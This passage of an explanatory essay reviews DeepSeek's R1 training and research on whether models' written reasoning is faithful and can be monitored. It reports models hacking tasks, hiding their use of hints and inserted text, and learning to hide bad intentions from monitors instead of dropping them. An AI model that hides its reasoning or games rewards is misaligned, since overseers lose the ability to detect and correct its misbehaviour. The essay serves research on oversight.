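1. The model receives a question with a checkable answer and an instruction to reason before answering. It makes 16 attempts.
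2. A program scores each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping the reasoning separate from it. Nothing scores the content of the reasoning.
3. The training method compares each score with the rest of the group:

   advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model therefore becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the four right attempts. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

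R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, starting with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of these examples began as R1-Zero's output. DeepSeek kept the attempts with correct answers, had people rewrite some in a more conversational style, had another model rewrite more in that style, and had people check the results. It also added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly less accurate.

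Later in the process, DeepSeek trained R1 on about 800,000 further examples. Around 600,000 of them were reasoning problems, with solutions that an earlier version of the model had written and DeepSeek had filtered for correctness. The whole set averaged 5,355 tokens an example:

804,745 examples × 5,355 tokens ≈ 4.3 billion tokens

MIRI's 30 million words would be about 40 million tokens, or roughly a hundredth of that.

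| Approach | Written reasoning | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's plan for 100 runs | About 30 million words, including the story | Human authors |
| Scratchpads for polynomials (Nye and colleagues) | 10,000 worked examples | A program |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (Wei and colleagues) | 8 worked examples | The researchers |
| R1-Zero | No demonstrations after general training | – |
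| R1 | A few thousand examples, then about 800,000, most with reasoning | Mostly models, with human editing and checks |

The LessWrong reader was therefore right about R1-Zero but wrong about R1, which learned from a huge amount of synthetic thought-annotated text. DeepSeek acknowledged that even R1-Zero's general training included web pages with a lot of reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models. MIRI's idea that thought-annotated text would be useful has held up fairly well, but models turned out to be a cheaper source of it than people. In 2021 MIRI had little choice but to pay people, because no model could have written a usable run.

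The same reader thought Soares had made a good call in guessing that such training might make models more capable. Written reasoning has clearly done so in mathematics and programming, but Soares was thinking of storytelling, where the evidence is weaker. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) found that reasoning improved a model's accuracy on seven of eight sets of questions. On the eighth, HellaSwag, the model had to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, and its accuracy fell from 71% to 66%. HellaSwag is the closest of the eight to storytelling, but a multiple-choice test of one older model is weak evidence about a story of 1,000 steps.

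DeepSeek's method also doesn't transfer easily to what MIRI wanted. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether Lior's joke suits the scene. DeepSeek wrote that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, because a model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring system. For those tasks it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Its 800,000 examples included some creative writing and role-playing, but nearly all the examples were single exchanges rather than long interactions.

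It is also unclear whether R1's reasoning is human-like in the way MIRI hoped. DeepSeek gave it a first-person, conversational style mainly because users preferred it, and warned that this could lead people to trust the model too much. Some readers of MIRI's announcement had raised the same worry in 2021.

### Whether the thoughts explain the output

Higher scores do not settle MIRI's main question, which was whether written thoughts give people access to what drives a model's output. Lanham and colleagues ran something like MIRI's editing test, with multiple-choice questions in place of stories. (One of the researchers was Evan Hubinger, whose survey MIRI had cited in its announcement.)

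They took the reasoning of a model about the size of GPT-3, replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, and let the model continue from there. In one example, the reasoning did determine the answer. The model had to find the share of a people called Huhulians who own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option, and chose 4.67%.

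In a related test, they cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for the answer. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. The science results fit the 2021 objection that separate mechanisms might produce the thoughts and the story.

Larger models generally relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) less often than it changed those of a model with 13 billion. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a more capable model can often reach the answer without writing out its reasoning. This complicates MIRI's plan to wait for a better model if GPT-3 could not use the data. A better model would probably have learned to write more convincing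 thoughts, but it might also have needed them less to produce the next line of a story.

Reasoning models might do better, since their training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with hints. In one version, they showed a model several easy questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then a harder question with a square beside an option that might be wrong. If the model switched to the marked option, its reasoning should have mentioned the square. DeepSeek's model mentioned it 25% of the time, a Gemini model from Google 35%, and a Qwen model from Alibaba 17%, compared with 3% for the best model without this kind of training.

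How often models acknowledge using a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports that models acknowledged a leaked answer only 1–3% of the time, but acknowledged correct hints written as equations more than 80% of the time. One plausible reason is that a model has to work through an equation but can just copy an answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) has the most encouraging figures for MIRI's hypothesis. It covers 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced one of 12 reasoning models. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in its final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, so the reasoning mentioned it about 88% of the time. The reasoning often contained information missing from the visible answer, as MIRI had hoped its own hidden thoughts would. Chua and Evans tested different models and hints, so the difference between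 their figures and these is not good evidence that models have improved.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes another experiment, even closer to MIRI's editing test. Inserting new text into a model's reasoning reliably changed the output, but the models rarely acknowledged the inserted text. R1 did so 5.1% of the time when the text was extreme and 35.3% when it was plausible. An operator can therefore steer a model by editing its thoughts, as MIRI hoped, but can't count on the model to report the edit.

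### How the access could be lost

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several leading AI companies and safety organisations, argued that developers should monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Models that cheated on a task had often revealed this in their reasoning, with remarks such as "Let's hack".

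They gave two reasons why this might work. First, models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could remove that habit. Second, models have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. The result of a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which people can usually read because the model learned from human language.

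Korbak and colleagues warned that this access was fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers might let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Training that directly rewards reasoning for its style or content might keep it readable but make it a worse guide to what the model is doing. MIRI's dataset could have helped with the first problem, much as DeepSeek's readable examples did. But it could also have contributed to the second, because it would have trained models to imitate a human dungeon master.

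Developers can also cause the second problem by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes, and that the same error affected two earlier models. If the reward system has access to the reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing down bad intentions rather than to stop acting on them.

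It is unclear how much harm this did. One of the post's authors guessed that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but did not think these accidents were the main cause. He suspected that ordinary training of the final answers mattered more, because a model that does not sharply separate its answers from its reasoning may carry habits from one to the other. He also expected such training to weaken models' tendency to write down their thoughts more than their need to do so on hard tasks.

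That need now seems to be weakening too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the leading companies had disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, and said the model could do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

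People outside the companies often cannot check these reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave customers summaries instead of the raw reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models left it out by default. A business building a product on one of these models may now see little more of its reasoning than the player in MIRI's project would have seen of the dungeon master's.

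Davies and Bearman also cite press reports that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, the model can do internally some of the long reasoning that earlier transformers had to write out. Training on human-written thoughts would not change that, because a model could learn to write such thoughts and still do its reasoning internally.
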